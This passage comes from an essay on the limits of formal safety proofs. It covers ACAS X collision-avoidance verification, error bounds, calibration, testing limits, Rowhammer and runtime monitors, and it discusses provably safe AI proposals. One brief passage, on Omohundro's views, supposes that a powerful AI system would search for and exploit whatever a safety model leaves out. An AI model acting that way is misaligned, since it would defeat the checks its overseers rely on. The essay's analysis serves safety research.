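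Real joints fall between fixed and pinned. A bolted plate bends and a concrete footing tilts in the soil, so a "fixed" end rotates slightly. Friction and bolts make a "pinned" end resist rotation. We can model such a joint as a spring. If neither end can move sideways and each resists with about 540 newton-metres per degree of rotation, the bar buckles at 63 kN, which corresponds to K = 0.77. Joints five times as stiff raise the buckling load to 108 kN, well short of the 151 kN for perfectly fixed ends.

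Engineers usually use charts that compare the stiffness of the columns and beams meeting at a joint, or choose a cautious value, rather than measure the stiffness of every joint. The commentary to the American specification for steel buildings recommends K = 0.65 for a column with both ends nominally fixed, which makes the calculated buckling load 41% lower than for perfectly fixed ends. If the top cannot move sideways, K = 1 is more cautious, because any resistance to rotation at the ends raises the buckling load.

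That last argument depends on the bracing. If both ends are fixed against rotation but the top can move sideways, K is already 1, and it is higher if the joints rotate slightly. A wall or diagonal brace elsewhere in the building may be all that stops the top from moving sideways. If a later owner removes it, the proof no longer applies to the column, even though the column itself is unchanged.

### People, weather and other machines

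The surroundings of a vehicle or a power plant include its operators, other traffic, the weather and whoever maintains it. A safety proof has to make an assumption about each one that matters, just as the proof about the stopping car assumed that the obstacle was stationary.

In 2024 a container ship lost electrical power and struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed, six people died, and the port was blocked for 11 weeks. A calculation of how the bridge carries traffic and wind can be correct without covering a ship collision. Adding the ship to the model moves the boundary outward, but someone then has to state what can go wrong on the ship. Power sources in an ordinary circuit diagram never fail, so a proof from the diagram that the ship keeps its power would be trivial and worthless.

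### The ACAS X verification

The formal verification of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, shows how much such assumptions matter in a real product. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to succeed TCAS, which large passenger aircraft already carried. When another aircraft, called the intruder, comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, to descend or to avoid one of these. It never advises a turn. The specification requires that the two aircraft never come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft (30 m) vertically of each other at the same time.

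Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, modelled such an encounter and proved theorems about it in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. They made these assumptions:

- The pilot starts to follow an advisory after a limited delay. The ACAS X design assumes at most 5 seconds, or 3 seconds for an advisory that strengthens an earlier one.
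- The pilot then accelerates vertically at g/4 or more, where g is the acceleration of gravity, until the aircraft reaches the advised climb or descent rate. For strengthened advisories the figure is g/3.
- Before reacting, the pilot may accelerate up or down, but only within a set limit.
- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed. The pilot's own aircraft does not turn or change its horizontal speed either.

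The proof is based on the path of a pilot who does the minimum needed to comply with an advisory. If the advisory is to climb at 1,500 ft per minute or more, a pilot who reacts at once and does only the minimum follows a parabola and then a straight line, and every other compliant path lies on or above this one. If the intruder always stays far enough below the minimum path, no compliant pilot can come too close to the intruder. Jeannin and colleagues call the corresponding starting positions and speeds the safe region. They proved that if an encounter starts in the safe region, and ACAS X issues only advisories that meet the region's condition, the aircraft never come too close.

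Delay, acceleration and speed are variables in the theorem, so it holds for any values, but the values determine how large the safe region is. If an aircraft is in level flight and its pilot should climb, it never drops below its starting height as long as the pilot reacts at once. But if the pilot takes 5 seconds to react and accelerates downward at g/3 in the meantime, the aircraft drops 134 ft during the delay and another 179 ft before an upward acceleration of g/4 stops the descent. This assumption about the pilot therefore adds 313 ft to the airspace that the intruder must stay out of.

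### Which advisories failed

ACAS X chooses its advisories from a large table of scores, which a computer optimised in advance to make near-collisions unlikely without disturbing pilots too often. The theorem doesn't show that the table follows the safe regions, so the researchers checked its entries one by one. A companion paper, *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), reports the result for all 648,591,384,375 entries. With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, the advisory failed the check in about 15.2 billion entries, or 2.3%, even though another available advisory would have passed. The other 97.7% include situations in which no advisory passes, so not all of them were safe.

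The designers of ACAS X objected that many of these failures were false alarms. The system often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it later if necessary, but the theorem assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory forever. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved another theorem for advisories that a later one can still correct. The number of failures fell from billions to millions, but the count depended heavily on the assumptions about the pilot. The table gives the failures in millions of entries.

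| Pilot starts to follow the first and the second advisory after | Almost no acceleration before reacting | Up to g/2 before reacting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s and 1 s | 266 | 399 |
| 1 s and 2 s | 100 | 164 |
| 3 s and 5 s | 39 | 669 |
| 5 s and 7 s | 32 | 899 |

The right-hand column also lets the pilot exceed the minimum acceleration by up to g/4 when following an advisory. In the bottom row, the count for the same software differs by a factor of 28 between two assumptions about the pilot. The falling numbers in the middle column do not mean that slow pilots are safer, because entries for which no advisory passes do not count as failures, and the number of these entries rises from 11.0 to 11.6 billion as the delay grows.

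Some of the failures were real defects. In one case, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 1,980 ft per minute, and an intruder 600 ft above it is descending at 1,500 ft per minute. If neither changes its vertical speed, they will pass in 20 seconds with about 560 ft of vertical separation. The table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys and levels off, the intruder descends to within about 30 ft of the aircraft's height unless a later advisory corrects the mistake. The developers had independently found the same behaviour in simulations. In a similar case, the researchers traced much of the problem to inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet.

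In another case, later advice could not correct the failure. Both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 ft above and descending faster. ACAS X advises the pilot to keep descending at 2,000 ft per minute. The strongest advisory to descend requires only 2,500 ft per minute, which is too slow to avoid the intruder. An initial advisory not to descend, or to climb, would have kept a safe manoeuvre available.

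The check also assumes that the positions and speeds of both aircraft are known exactly, whereas ACAS X has to estimate them from sensors. It covers only the entries in the table, although in flight the system interpolates between them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore describe the comparison as a thorough test of the table rather than a verification of it.

### When other people do something else

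The assumption that pilots follow their advisories has failed in practice. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew obeyed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was advising them to climb. The other crew followed its TCAS advisory to descend. A proof that assumes compliance does not cover this accident, since the controller is outside the model.

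An intruder may also turn or climb. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) treated the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions and may make matters worse, perhaps out of confusion. They proved that under stated conditions the pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision. They still had to limit the intruder's vertical acceleration, because nobody can guarantee an escape from an aircraft that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

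Allowing the intruder even a modest acceleration makes a large difference. Suppose both aircraft are in level flight at the same height, 20 seconds before they meet. A pilot who waits 5 seconds and then climbs at 1,500 ft per minute gains about 340 ft, more than enough to clear an intruder that flies straight. But an intruder that can accelerate up or down at g/10 may be anywhere within about 640 ft of its original height when they meet. The same climb no longer guarantees safety, so the pilot needs an earlier warning or a stronger manoeuvre.

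The ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a method that derives the safe region from the aircraft's path automatically. A person must still choose the pilot's delay and decide whether the intruder may turn. However, the realistic assumptions also required new mathematics. Cleaveland and colleagues had to move to a logic for games to let the intruder make its own decisions, so in this case progress on the model depended partly on progress in proof methods.

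### Can anyone know the initial state?

A prediction needs initial conditions as well as the right equations and boundary conditions. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson argues that good data on initial conditions won't be available for most threats from AI in the near term, and that collecting it is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a model. His example is the human brain, which he thinks a precise model of many of these threats would have to include. In 2024, after years of work, researchers at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, and people still had to correct its errors.

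Better measurement may also help very little. The motion of a 15 cm pencil balanced on its tip is a well-posed problem, but any small lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every tenth of a second. Measuring the initial lean a thousand times more accurately extends a useful prediction by only 0.7 seconds. Hadamard's third requirement guarantees that a small enough initial error stays small for a given time, but not that any instrument can measure that accurately.

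The reply to Dickson is that a proof can cover a whole set of starting points, so it does not need the exact one. The *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), from the British research agency ARIA, proposes that developers deploy an AI system only if the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below a chosen limit for all of an infinite family of plausible initial conditions. The ACAS X theorem already has a similar form, since it covers every position and speed in the safe region.

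For example, when a weight of mass m moves on a frictionless spring of stiffness k, the total energy ½mv² + ½kx² never changes, where v is the weight's velocity and x is its displacement from the rest position. If k = 100 N/m and the weight starts with at most 0.5 joules, it can therefore never move more than 10 cm from its rest position. The proof requires only this bound on the initial energy, not the weight's starting position or direction of motion.

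A larger set of starting states makes the theorem more widely applicable but harder to prove, and if the set is too large, the theorem is false. If a wall stands 20 cm from the rest position, one can prove that a weight starting with less than 2 joules of energy never touches it. With more energy, the weight may hit the wall, so no proof can cover a set that includes such states. Similarly, the safe region for ACAS X has to exclude states where two aircraft are flying head-on at the same height and are already too close to avoid each other. Air traffic control or the pilots have to prevent that situation, which adds another assumption about the system's surroundings.

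The reply therefore answers Dickson when a coarse measurement can place the system inside a set small enough for a proof. Radar and other sensors can often do this for aircraft, as long as the proof allows for their errors. For the effect of a new virus on the human body, researchers would need a set that includes the people at risk and a proof that the virus harms none of them. Nobody knows of a quantity that could be used in this proof as energy is used for the spring, so replacing one unknown body with a set of plausible bodies does not make the proof feasible.

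## Error bounds: how far reality may depart from the model

A proof that covers every plausible starting state still assumes that the equations correctly describe what happens next. No equations do so exactly, so the author also has to state how far the real system may depart from them.

Suppose a program predicts that a car braking at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s stops within 50 m. The table shows four ways this prediction can be wrong, with invented but plausible figures.

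| Source of error | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The brakes really deliver 3.8 m/s² | The car needs 2.6 m more |
| Numerical computation | The program treats the speed as constant within each step of 0.1 s | The program gives 51 m instead of 50 m |
| Measurement | The radar overstates the distance to the obstacle | The car has 0.5 m less room |
| Model form | The brakes take 0.4 s to build up to full force | The car needs 4.0 m more |

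Engineers can reduce the first three errors without changing the model. More brake tests narrow the range for the deceleration, time steps of 0.01 s cut the numerical error to 0.1 m, and a better radar reduces the measurement error. The last error, model-form error, remains because an equation with constant deceleration cannot represent deceleration that builds up gradually. This kind of error is usually the hardest to bound, since its size depends on something the model leaves out.

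### Certified numerical bounds

Numerical error is the only one of the four errors that we can bound mathematically without new measurements. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) does this for a treatment of irregular heartbeat that destroys heart tissue with electric pulses. It bounds the error in the computed impedance, here just the electrical resistance, between an electrode in the heart and a grounded box around it.

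The method computes a lower and an upper bound on the impedance. At a fixed voltage, the true electric potential dissipates less power than any other potential with the same boundary values, so a trial potential overstates the power and gives an impedance that is too low. At a fixed total current, the true current dissipates less power than any other that conserves charge, so a trial current gives an impedance that is too high. A small checking program evaluates both bounds and tracks its own rounding errors. In the best run, the bounds were 93.9502742 and 93.9502758 ohms.

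The usual check on such programs is to repeat the calculation on finer and finer grids and see whether the answers converge. Dovelos put five plausible one-line bugs into a correct program, and all five wrong answers converged. One bug insulated the top boundary, which the specification required to be grounded, and this shifted the impedance by only 0.2%. The checking program caught all five bugs, but Dovelos acknowledges that five bugs in one problem are too few for statistics.

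These bounds assume the conductivities in the specification, 0.25 S/m for heart tissue and 0.7 S/m for blood. If the true values were both 10% higher, the impedance would be about 85.4 ohms. The numerical error would still be less than two millionths of an ohm, but the parameter error would be 8.5 ohms, and the checker could not detect it. Dovelos states that the certificate covers only numerical error, and that validation is needed to show whether the model describes tissue.

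### How a proof carries an error forward

Most safety proofs depend on how a small error in the equations affects the system some time later. Let z be the state of the model, which follows z′ = f(z). The real state x starts at the same point but follows x′ = f(x) + d(t), where d is the model's error in the rate of change. Suppose that d never exceeds e in size and that f has Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving the state by some distance changes f by at most L times that distance.

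Let D be the gap between x and z. It grows partly because of d, which contributes at most e, and partly because f may take different values at the two states, which contributes at most L·D. So D′ ≤ L·D + e, and since D starts at zero, it can never exceed the solution of D′ = L·D + e. This gives

D(t) ≤ (e/L)(exp(Lt) − 1).

If instead the dynamics contract, meaning that f by itself shrinks the gap between any two states at a rate of at least λ, then D′ ≤ −λD + e, and the gap never exceeds e/λ, however long the system runs. The table compares the cases for a model whose rate of change is wrong by at most 0.05 m/s.

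| What f does to an existing gap | Largest gap after 3 s | Largest gap after 10 s |
|---|---|---|
| Widens it at up to 1 per second | 0.95 m | about 1,100 m |
| Leaves it unchanged | 0.15 m | 0.50 m |
| Shrinks it at 1 per second | 0.048 m | 0.050 m |

A model of an underwater robot inspecting a dam might assume still water when there is really a current of up to 0.05 m/s. With its motors off, the robot drifts as the middle row describes. If its controller drives it back at 1 m/s for every metre of displacement, the bottom row applies, and the current never pushes it more than 5 cm off position. The top row describes unstable systems such as the balanced pencil.

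The bound depends heavily on which theorem the author uses. The functions f(z) = z and f(z) = −z both have a Lipschitz constant L of 1, although the first drives states apart and the second brings them together. An author who knows only L would therefore get a bound of 1,100 m for the hovering robot as well. Proving that the robot's dynamics contract makes the bound about 22,000 times smaller without any new measurements.

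A theorem of this kind assumes the error bound e but cannot supply its value. If the current is really 0.2 m/s, the robot may end up 20 cm off position, even though the proof that it stays within 5 cm is still valid mathematics. A proof assistant can at least ensure that e appears among the hypotheses. Krippendorf and colleagues observe that physicists do not usually write such error bounds down, and that formalization would force them to.

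The value of e also has to hold wherever the system might go. If an engineer measured the current only within a few metres of the dam, a bound of 1,100 m includes places where e is unknown, and the argument fails. A careful proof shows that the robot stays within the measured region for as long as the bound is needed.

### Estimating the error from experiments

The direct way to find e is to compare the model with the real system. The engineer might switch off the robot's motors, record its position and calculate how fast it drifts. If the position sensor is accurate to 1 cm, two readings taken 0.1 s apart can give a speed that is wrong by 0.2 m/s, four times the quantity of interest. Readings taken 10 s apart reduce this error to 0.002 m/s, but they give only the average speed, so they don't show short surges.

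Parameters cause a further difficulty, because engineers usually fit them to the same measurements. The car whose brakes build up over 0.4 s and then deliver 4 m/s² stops in 54 m in a test from 20 m/s. An engineer who assumes constant deceleration will calculate b = 3.7 m/s² from this test, and the model will then match it. But from 10 m/s the model predicts 13.5 m, and the car needs 14.5 m. The fitted value of b compensates for the model-form error at 20 m/s but leaves a dangerous underestimate of the stopping distance at 10 m/s.

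Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed the standard statistical treatment in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). They add a separate term for the model's systematic error, called the discrepancy. In the notation of *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025), slightly simplified, a measurement at input x is

y(x) = m(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε,

where m is the model's prediction, θ stands for its parameters, δ is the discrepancy and ε is the measurement noise. For the car, x is the initial speed and θ is the deceleration b. Kennedy and O'Hagan describe δ beforehand by a probability distribution over smooth functions, then estimate θ and δ together from the data.

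The data alone cannot separate b from the discrepancy δ. The 54 m test fits b = 4 with a discrepancy of 4 m just as well as b = 3.7 with no discrepancy. Tests at more speeds don't help by themselves, because for every value of b some function δ makes up the difference at every speed. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) calls the two fundamentally confounded and notes that the initial assumptions about δ may keep influencing the estimated parameters no matter how much data is collected.

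An assumption about the form of δ can resolve this. A car whose brakes build up gradually travels an extra distance roughly proportional to its speed, so the engineer might assume δ(v) = cv. The tests from 20 and 10 m/s then give two equations with two unknowns, and solving them gives the correct values, b = 4.0 m/s² and c = 0.2 s. The assumed form came from knowing how brakes work, not from the data. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) lists several statistical remedies that similarly restrict which discrepancies the method will consider.

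How much the confusion matters depends on what the proof needs. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, point out that the method can estimate parameters badly and still predict the physical system well. If engineers have tested the car at every speed the proof covers, they can bound the total error without knowing what causes it. They need to separate the causes when the proof goes beyond the tests, for example to a heavier load or a steeper hill.

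Sometimes the specification concerns a quantity that the experiments cannot measure. For example, it may limit the temperature at a battery's core when the engineer can record only the surface temperature. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) shows that a discrepancy term fitted to the surface data gives no information about how the same flaw in the model affects the core. The engineer has to correct the part of the model where the flaw lies, such as the equation for heat flow inside the battery, so that the correction affects both temperatures.

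### What failure-free trials can show

Even a good experiment samples only some of the conditions. Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n and lower when p is larger. So n trials without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that p is at most about 3/n.

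For the self-driving car that drove a million miles without an intervention, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is three per million miles. A bound of one would be too low, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of a clean record over that distance.

An error bound based on the largest error observed can support a claim that the error rarely exceeds the bound, but not that it never does. If a robot drifts at no more than 0.05 m/s in 100 independent trials, an engineer can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of drifts under the same conditions are faster.

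Testing alone is not a practical way to show that a disaster is extremely rare. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years, and the aircraft and their surroundings would have to stay the same throughout. Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical testing can't establish such rates. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They calculated that after t hours without failure, and with no other evidence, one should give a system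 only about even odds of surviving another t hours.

A formal proof does not remove this limit if its error bound comes from counting. By the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ from Dalrymple and colleagues, keeping the risk below one in a billion per hour at ten steps per second requires an error probability ε below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per step. Supporting that figure with error-free steps alone would take about 10¹⁴ of them, which is again three billion hours.

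Engineers get around the limit by adding assumptions. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, if two redundant components fail independently, each at a rate of at most 1/n, they fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². To reach a combined rate of one failure in a billion hours, each component needs a rate of only about one in 32,000 hours, which takes about 95,000 hours of testing to show. But if the components are sensors and ice blocks both once every 100,000 hours, the combined failure rate is 10,000 times higher than calculated. Butler and Finelli made the same objection to redundant software, arguing that no feasible experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently at such low rates.

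Another approach is to measure how close the system comes to failing instead of counting failures. Suppose brake tests give an average deceleration of 6 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s². If the results follow a normal distribution exactly, the deceleration falls below 4 m/s² about once in 80 billion stops. Without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, one can prove only that this happens in at most 2.2% of stops. A few hundred tests can't show whether the normal curve is accurate so far from the average, and the curve doesn't account for failures such as a burst brake line.

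### Too wide or too narrow

Suppose the robot must hover 30 cm from the dam. With the controller described above, the engineer can prove that it never touches the wall if the assumed maximum current is below 0.3 m/s. If the engineer cautiously allows for 0.5 m/s, the robot might move 50 cm, so the safety claim is false in the model and no proof exists. The engineer then has to keep the robot farther away, strengthen its controller or find evidence for a smaller current. If the engineer instead assumes 0.05 m/s and a passing boat creates a current of 0.4 m/s, the proof is still valid but the robot may hit the dam.

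An error bound that is too wide makes the proof fail, so the author finds out at once, but one that is too narrow makes the proof easier, and the proof assistant will not reveal the mistake. An author under pressure to deliver a proof will therefore be tempted to narrow the bound until the proof succeeds.

A conservative over-approximation is a model that allows more behaviour than the real system can show, for example by letting a current of up to 0.1 m/s change direction at any moment. If the real current stays within this limit, the robot's real path is among the paths in the model, so a proof that no path in the model reaches the wall covers the real path too. If a path in the model does reach the wall, the real robot may still be safe, because it may never take that path.

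Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the same treatment for people, whose behaviour nobody can predict accurately. The model would allow each person a set of possible actions, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe for all of them. Such a model can easily become too cautious. A car travelling at 20 m/s takes 5.5 s to stop under the earlier assumptions, and in that time a pedestrian walking briskly at 2 m/s covers 11 m. If the model allows every pedestrian to walk in any direction at any time, no car can be proved safe at this speed while anyone is within 11 m of its path. Human drivers pass pavements at such speeds because pedestrians rarely step out in front of them.

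A probabilistic guarantee can use that fact. The model allows dangerous behaviour but assigns it a probability, and the proof shows that the total risk stays below a limit. But if that probability is estimated by counting pedestrians, the 3/n rule applies to it as well.

The conditions also have to stay the same. Dovelos compared certified bounds with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the width of an interval from the errors on past examples. The predictions came from neural networks that estimate the impedance of the heart electrode. The conformal intervals were supposed to contain the true value 90% of the time. They did so in 17 of 18 test cases within the range of the training data, but in none of the 14 cases outside it. The certified bounds contained the true value in all 32 cases, although they were up to 25% wide outside the range. They depend on the equations rather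 than on past examples, so they hold for new inputs as long as the equations do.

### Where the missing piece is a theorem

Engineers sometimes have a good model but no usable bound on its consequences, so e is not always the difficult part. The choice of shapes in a calculation can cause this. Suppose a program encloses all the positions a robot might occupy in a square with horizontal and vertical sides. If the real set of positions is such a square and turns by 45 degrees at each step, the program turns its previous square and encloses the result in a new one with sides 41% longer. After eight steps, the real square is back where it started, but the program's square has sides 16 times as long. A safety proof based on it might fail although the robot is safe, and no measurement would help. A circle would avoid the problem because turning it doesn't change it.

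Turbulent flow is a much harder case. Experiments support the Navier–Stokes equations extremely well for air at moderate speeds, but the error of an approximate solution is hard to bound. In a standard estimate, the bound on the difference between two flows grows exponentially at a rate set by the steepest velocity gradient. Around the 10 cm ball, where the speed changes by 20 m/s across 0.3 mm, this rate is about 67,000 per second. Even at half that rate, the bound grows by a factor of more than 10¹⁴ in a millisecond.

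Engineers need averages, such as the drag on a wing, rather than a prediction of every eddy. Experiments show these averages to be fairly steady, and engineers calculate them from simplified equations with parameters fitted to data. No generally usable theorem bounds the error in the calculated averages. Mathematicians have made some progress in simple settings. In 1992 Charles Doering and Peter Constantin proved an upper limit on the average energy that a fluid dissipates between two sliding plates, but the limit is well above the measured values. For a real wing, missing mathematics does block the proof, as the rival view holds, although an engineer who had that mathematics would still have to make assumptions about gusts.

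Research on neural networks that solve differential equations shows what such a theorem adds. A physics-informed neural network learns a function that approximately satisfies a given equation. Its residual at a point is the amount by which the function fails to satisfy the equation there. Developers usually check the residual at a finite number of points, which can badly understate the largest residual. In *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2023), Eiras, Bibi and colleagues tested a published network that models how contaminants spread through groundwater. The largest squared residual they found was 0.0011 with 10,000 random points and 21.09 with a million.

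∂-CROWN bounds the residual at every point of a continuous region. It encloses each nonlinear part of the network between two straight lines, carries these bounds through the network and its derivatives, and splits the region into smaller pieces where the bounds are too loose. For the groundwater network, it gave a proven upper bound of 21.34 on the squared residual. The calculation took about 28 days on a laptop, whereas the network makes a prediction in under 3 milliseconds.

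Eiras and colleagues state that this gives no formal guarantee about the distance between the network's answer and the true solution. A residual is an error in the rate of change, which is e in the inequality for error growth, so a residual of 0.05 can lead to an error of 5 cm or of 1,100 m. For an ordinary differential equation with a known Lipschitz constant, the inequality converts a bound on the residual into a bound on the error. For quantities that vary in space as well as time, each equation needs its own stability theorem.

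*Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons et al., 2026) derives such results for several standard equations and combines them with certified residuals. For Poisson's equation, which describes steady temperatures among other things, it proves that the error is at most 0.0040, and the actual error was 0.0018. For the Van der Pol equation, which describes an oscillating circuit, the certified bound was about 50 times the actual error in the easiest case and about 190 times in the hardest. The bounds for both equations are valid, but an engineer with a tight safety margin could use only the one for Poisson's equation.

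These theorems quantify Hadamard's requirement of continuous dependence by bounding how much the solution can change when the equation changes slightly. *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025) notes that the bounds often follow from existing results on well-posedness. Where mathematicians have not proved such a result, a certified residual does not by itself bound the error in the solution. If OpenAI's claimed blow-up proof is correct, no bound of this kind for the forced Navier–Stokes equations can hold for every smooth force at all times.

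Occasionally a better theorem makes it unnecessary to know the solution error. Engineers often prove that a system returns to rest by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity that, like the energy of a pendulum with friction, decreases along every motion until the system is at rest. They can train a neural network to approximate the solution of an equation for such a function. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (Liu, 2026) shows that bounding the residual in one direction is enough to make the network's output a valid Lyapunov function, even if it differs from the true solution. If the function decreases with some margin, the same argument also tolerates a small error in the model. The proof gives the largest model error that the margin can absorb, but only measurements can show whether the real error is smaller.

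## Designing and monitoring a system so that its model holds

Engineers who cannot find a good model of a system can sometimes change the system so that a simple model describes it well. The hovering robot was a small example. Its controller made the dynamics contract, which kept a model error from growing.

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who has argued with the physicist Max Tegmark for provably safe AI systems, relies on this idea in his replies to Dickson. People often object to software verification that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Omohundro answers that we only need to verify software designed for verification, and he thinks the same holds for physical systems. For example, nobody can predict how long some searches will run, but a designer can add a time limit and a safe action for when a search exceeds it, and then prove that the program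 always responds in time.

Omohundro adds that most engineering disciplines use a stack of models, each justifying the one above it. He also holds that the accuracy a model needs depends on who might attack the system. A rough model is often good enough against a typical human attacker, but a powerful AI system would look for whatever the model leaves out.

### How voltages come to behave like bits

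Programmers treat a chip as handling zeros and ones, though its wires carry voltages that vary continuously and pick up noise. In one long-used family of 5-volt chips, a logic gate sending a 0 must output at most 0.4 V, while a gate receiving a signal must accept anything up to 0.8 V as a 0. A gate sending a 1 must output at least 2.4 V, and the receiving gate must accept anything from 2.0 V upwards as a 1. The 0.4 V difference in each case is the noise margin.

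These rules allow a short proof. If every gate obeys them and the noise on each wire never exceeds 0.4 V, every gate receives the right bits and therefore sends the right bits, however long the chain of gates. The noise doesn't accumulate, because each gate outputs a clean voltage. In a chain of a thousand analogue amplifiers that each add an error of up to 0.01 V, the total error could reach 10 V.

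Timing needs a margin too. A voltage that changes from 0 to 1 passes through the range between 0.8 and 2.0 V, where a receiving gate's response is unspecified. Designers avoid this problem by using registers, which are storage elements that copy their inputs only when a clock ticks. Suppose a signal takes at most 0.8 nanoseconds to get from one register to the next and settle, and a register needs a steady input for the last 0.1 nanoseconds before a tick. If the clock ticks every nanosecond, the margin is 0.1 nanoseconds, and the designer can ignore what the voltages do between ticks.

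The scheme can fail where signals enter the chip from outside. A signal such as a key press may change just as a register copies it, and the register can then hover between 0 and 1. No design can prevent this entirely, but the probability that the register is still hovering falls exponentially with time. If it falls by a factor of 2.7 every 20 picoseconds, waiting one more nanosecond lowers it by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. Designers therefore make the circuit wait a clock tick or two before using such a signal.

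Each of these measures makes the chip run slower or use more power than its transistors require. In return, people can prove theorems about programs without mentioning voltage.

### When denser memory broke the model

A computer's main memory stores each bit as electric charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory typically restores every row of cells once every 64 milliseconds. In the digital model, reading one row never changes another. This stopped being true as manufacturers packed the cells closer together. Opening the same row repeatedly disturbs the neighbouring rows, and some of their cells lose their charge before the memory restores it, an effect called Rowhammer. Yoongu Kim and colleagues, in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014), found it in 110 of the 129 memory modules tested, in some cases after only 139,000 accesses. A 2020 follow-up found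 that the most vulnerable new chips needed less than a tenth as many accesses as the oldest ones.

Ordinary programs almost never open one row that often within 64 milliseconds, so a memory could be used normally for years without showing the problem. But whoever writes a program controls which addresses it reads, so attackers can cause the effect deliberately and use it to extract cryptographic keys and get around the barriers between programs. A proof that a program keeps its keys secret is still valid in the digital model, but it no longer guarantees that they stay secret on such a chip.

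Engineers can make the model hold again by restoring every row more often. Opening and closing a row takes about 50 nanoseconds, so 139,000 accesses take about 7 milliseconds. Restoring every row every 7 milliseconds would prevent the errors in that chip, but a memory that normally spends 3% of its time on this task would then spend more than a quarter. Manufacturers chose defences with less overhead, and attackers found ways around several of them.

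Omohundro proposes that researchers build a formal model of the electrical disturbance between memory rows and derive every harmful access pattern from it. AI systems would then rewrite programs so that they provably never produce one. This would improve on patching, but the model has to include every mechanism that matters. *RowPress* (Luo et al., 2023) showed that keeping a row open for a long time also flips bits in its neighbours, with far fewer accesses than opening it repeatedly would take. A proof that a program never opens any row too often would not have ruled out these bit flips.

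### What an adversary changes

Suppose a model is wrong in one out of a billion situations. If situations arise by chance, the system may run for years without encountering one where the model is wrong. An adversary who can find and create such a situation makes failure nearly certain. The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ then overstates the probability of safe operation, because ε was the probability of an error under ordinary conditions. The proof needs a bound that holds for everything the adversary can do.

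Omohundro therefore wants proofs that cover all the actions available to a given class of adversaries, but somebody still has to choose the class. For memory, "any program that runs on this computer" would be a reasonable choice, but it doesn't include an attacker who can heat the chip or change its supply voltage.

Omohundro suggested that engineers write their design rules in Lean, so that a program can check whether an AI system's bridge design follows them. In a related objection, one of his critics replies that these rules work because the people who use them want a good bridge. Someone who wanted the bridge to collapse could follow every rule and exploit the gaps between them. Omohundro agrees that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, but he still sees a large benefit in the check, since anyone can run it without trusting the designer's competence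 or honesty. I think both are right, because the check catches a careless or corrupt designer who breaks a rule but doesn't stop a hostile one who exploits a missing rule.

### Checking the model while the system runs

Margins can also fail without an adversary, for example when a valve wears out. Engineers can therefore let the system compare its own behaviour with the model. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, described a way to derive this comparison from the safety proof itself. They use a water tank as their example, here with convenient numbers. The tank holds 100 litres. At least every 10 seconds, a controller measures the level x and sets the flow f, which is positive when water comes in and can drain at most 1 litre per second. In the model, the level changes at exactly the rate f. The tank never overflows if the controller always obeys

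−1 ≤ f ≤ (100 − x)/10,

because in 10 seconds the level then rises by at most 100 − x.

ModelPlex takes this proved model as its input. For any two successive measurements, the model explains the change if at least one of its possible runs leads from the earlier state to the later one. A theorem prover simplifies this condition in advance, removing the loop and the differential equation, until only arithmetic on the measured values remains. If the level goes from x to x⁺ in a time t, the conditions are:

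- the flow obeys the limit above
- x⁺ = x + f·t
- t is between 0 and 10 seconds, and neither level is negative.

The output is a monitor, a small program that checks these conditions at every step. Engineers can easily make mistakes when writing them by hand. For instance, the model resets its stopwatch to zero in each cycle, so an engineer might wrongly require t = 0. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover from the ACAS X work, derived the controller conditions for four case studies, including a cruise control and a mobile robot, in 0.3 to 23 seconds each.

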